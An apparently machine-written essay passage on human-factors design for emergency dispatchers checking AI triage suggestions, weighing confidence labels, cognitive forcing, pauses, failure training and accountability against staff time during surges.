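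The screen should probably show the relevant line from the call, not a paragraph defending the suggestion. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, describes an experiment in which extra text increased the reading load. Gegoff and colleagues think their display saved time because it used icons and graphs. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, adding a simple explanation to AI advice did not increase its influence on 86 intensive-care doctors. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task unaided. Checking a highlighted remark about a limp arm would take less effort than assessing the call unaided.

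A briefing before the shift adds no time to the review of each case. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people steering ships away from collisions were better at judging when to follow a decision aid if they had learned beforehand which factors it used. Dispatchers could similarly learn that their software has no data on which streets are flooded.

### Showing the AI's confidence

Half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" advice was right 90% of the time and "somewhat confident" advice 60%. The labels did not improve accuracy, speed or workload overall, although the students clearly used them, catching 74% of the errors labeled "somewhat confident" and 64% of those labeled "highly confident". Each block of 100 missions contained 25 errors, 20 of them with the lower label, so these students caught about 18 errors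 per block, as did the students without labels.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they could see how confident the aid was in its advice. But the low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. If a dispatch AI is right in 95% of cases, most of its low-confidence suggestions will probably be right too, and rejecting them all would produce disuse.

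In some studies that found a benefit from graded warnings, people also had a second task. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people may depend more on such cues, which would make confidence labels more useful in a surge. Nobody has tested this with the vehicle task, and the Swedish dispatchers who saw confidence levels hardly used them. Labels take almost no time to read, but a "highly confident" label on a wrong suggestion could discourage reviewers from making the check that would catch the error.

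### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means designing a screen so that people have to think about a case before they can accept the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. In one design they had to click to see the advice, in another they answered first and could then revise, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.

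When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people using these designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice and an explanation immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 8% for the group shown the advice immediately. But people with no AI found it in 49%. The three designs did not differ significantly.

Across all the meals, however, the forcing designs made no difference to performance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they also made people follow correct advice less often. This tradeoff is worse in dispatch, where correct suggestions may outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. If a forcing design cut the example desk's missed errors by a quarter, it would prevent about 0.8 errors an hour. Dispatchers would create as many new errors by rejecting another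 0.6% of the correct suggestions.

Newer results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that help people rely on AI more appropriately. Yet *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In Kokje, Lermer and colleagues' *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), 80 people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. When AI advice was optional, they asked for it on 26.5% of trials and did no better overall than when it always appeared.

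The wording of a prompt can affect how much reviewers over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed reduced it less, though people thought that question was more helpful. The results suggest that asking both may be useless or even harmful. A dispatch screen could ask what assumptions a low-priority rating depends on, such as that the patient can move both arms.

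*AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, recommends the further step of forming a judgment and at least one alternative before seeing the advice. That is sensible for a difficult diagnosis but would be hard to do in 24 seconds.

### What ten seconds costs

A ten-second pause on each of 150 cases an hour takes 25 of the 60 staff minutes the desk has for checking. If dispatchers do nothing useful during the pause and keep up with the queue, they have 14 seconds left per check and miss 4.7 errors an hour, compared with 3.4 without the pause. To keep misses at 3.4, the pause would have to make them find errors 1.7 times as fast in the time that remains. If they add the pause to their 24-second check, the queue grows by about ten cases an hour. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait would take 75 minutes an hour, more than the desk has for checking.

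How much a ten-second wait delays dispatchers depends on what the screen blocks. If it hides the suggestion, that time may be wasted. If it shows the transcript immediately but locks the "accept" button, the wait doesn't delay a dispatcher who would have read for 24 seconds anyway. It does delay one who would have accepted after three seconds, but that dispatcher may still spend the other seven looking at the queue.

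Asking reviewers for their own judgment first takes longer. In Swaroop and colleagues' first puzzle experiment, people under time pressure took 56 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the advice and 39 seconds when the advice came with the puzzle. Average scores were similar, at 0.75 and 0.72. At those speeds, a person would earn about 48 points an hour by answering first and 66 by seeing the advice immediately. An extra 17 seconds per case would add 42.5 minutes of review time each hour at the example desk. If dispatchers spent that time on top of their usual check, the queue would grow by 16 cases an hour.

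Dispatchers may not need all of those 17 seconds, because they form a view of the case while talking to the caller. They could enter a priority as they do now, and the software would flag only the cases where its own priority differed. If the two matched in 90% of cases, the desk would have 15 mismatches an hour to examine and could spend up to four minutes on each. This arrangement would miss errors that the dispatcher and the software both make, and it would lose any time the AI's suggestion would have saved. Kokje and colleagues tried a similar arrangement with faces and found no significant overall gain.

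Checklists also take up reviewers' time. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence from medicine that prompting doctors as they make a decision improves diagnosis more than teaching them about bias, but their own experiment didn't include a checklist. Three questions about arms, speech and face might take 15 seconds. Asking them about all 150 cases in an hour would take 37.5 minutes. If only 15 of those cases were falls, asking about the falls alone would take less than four minutes.

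### Training with failures and surge drills

Letting people see an aid fail during training seems to make them check it more. An early failure had the same effect in Manzey's second simulator experiment. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey reported in 2008 that, in an experiment with 24 people, those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterward, though not completely.

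The benefit may not extend to a different kind of failure. In a study reported in 2016, Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell trained 45 people on a simulated plant and tested them a week later. People who had trained with an aid that failed to detect faults were very prone to follow a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one. Training also led to differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test. Dispatchers should therefore practice with both missing alerts and wrong suggestions, and repeat the practice. It is unclear how often they should repeat it, because the study tested people after only a week and major storms are much further apart.

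A surge drill would add the missing pressure by running old calls at the pace of a storm, with known errors among the suggestions. No published experiment seems to have measured whether such drills help dispatchers catch more errors in a later surge. A drill that scores only speed might also teach dispatchers to skim, since Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept working fast after the timers were gone.

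Two two-hour drills a year for six dispatchers take only 24 staff hours, while a ten-second pause would take about 42 staff hours over 100 hours of surges. The drills also take place on quiet days, when the desk can spare the time.

### Accountability and reminders

Telling people that they will have to explain their decisions can reduce automation bias. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that students made fewer automation bias errors when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance. The same researchers had earlier found that accountability imposed from outside made no difference for professional pilots. Pilots who felt personally accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The studies used single sessions, so they can't show whether an instruction still works after months of routine shifts.

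Reminders to be careful and warnings about high stakes are less dependable. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), when people's trust seemed misplaced, the vehicle task's screen told them to take their time and check carefully, but their accuracy didn't improve. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) found that people checked more and caught more wrong advice on high-risk missions, but in 2025 Tatasciore and colleagues found no effect of risk on accuracy.

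### Which measures could backfire

| Measure | Staff time at 150 cases an hour | Effect on wrong advice | Tested under pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown as graphics | Saves 2.5 to 11 minutes | Little change in catch rate | Yes, and it did not offset the pressure |
| Confidence labels | About zero | No net gain in the vehicle task | Not in the vehicle task |
| Ten-second pause on every case | Costs up to 25 minutes | Fewer errors accepted with a 30-second wait | No |
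| Own judgment first | Costs up to 42.5 minutes | Less overreliance | Yes, with timers |
| Training with failures | None directly | More checking afterward | Not in a surge |
| Accountability for accuracy | None directly | Fewer errors among students | Not in a surge |

The last two rows don't show that people who check more also take longer. Dispatchers have time for that on a quiet night. To prepare them for surges, training needs to teach them where to look first, or the extra checking will lengthen the queue.

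Pauses, checklists and judgment-first steps are the most likely to backfire if they apply to every case. Switching them off when the queue grows would remove them when errors are most common, so it makes more sense to keep them for a few dangerous kinds of call. A ten-second lock on 15 fall calls an hour, for example, adds at most 2.5 minutes. The center should first test this mix of calls with and without the extra steps. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who got a random mix of designs scored 0.65 under time pressure, worse than people who had either design throughout, though the second experiment found no such difference.
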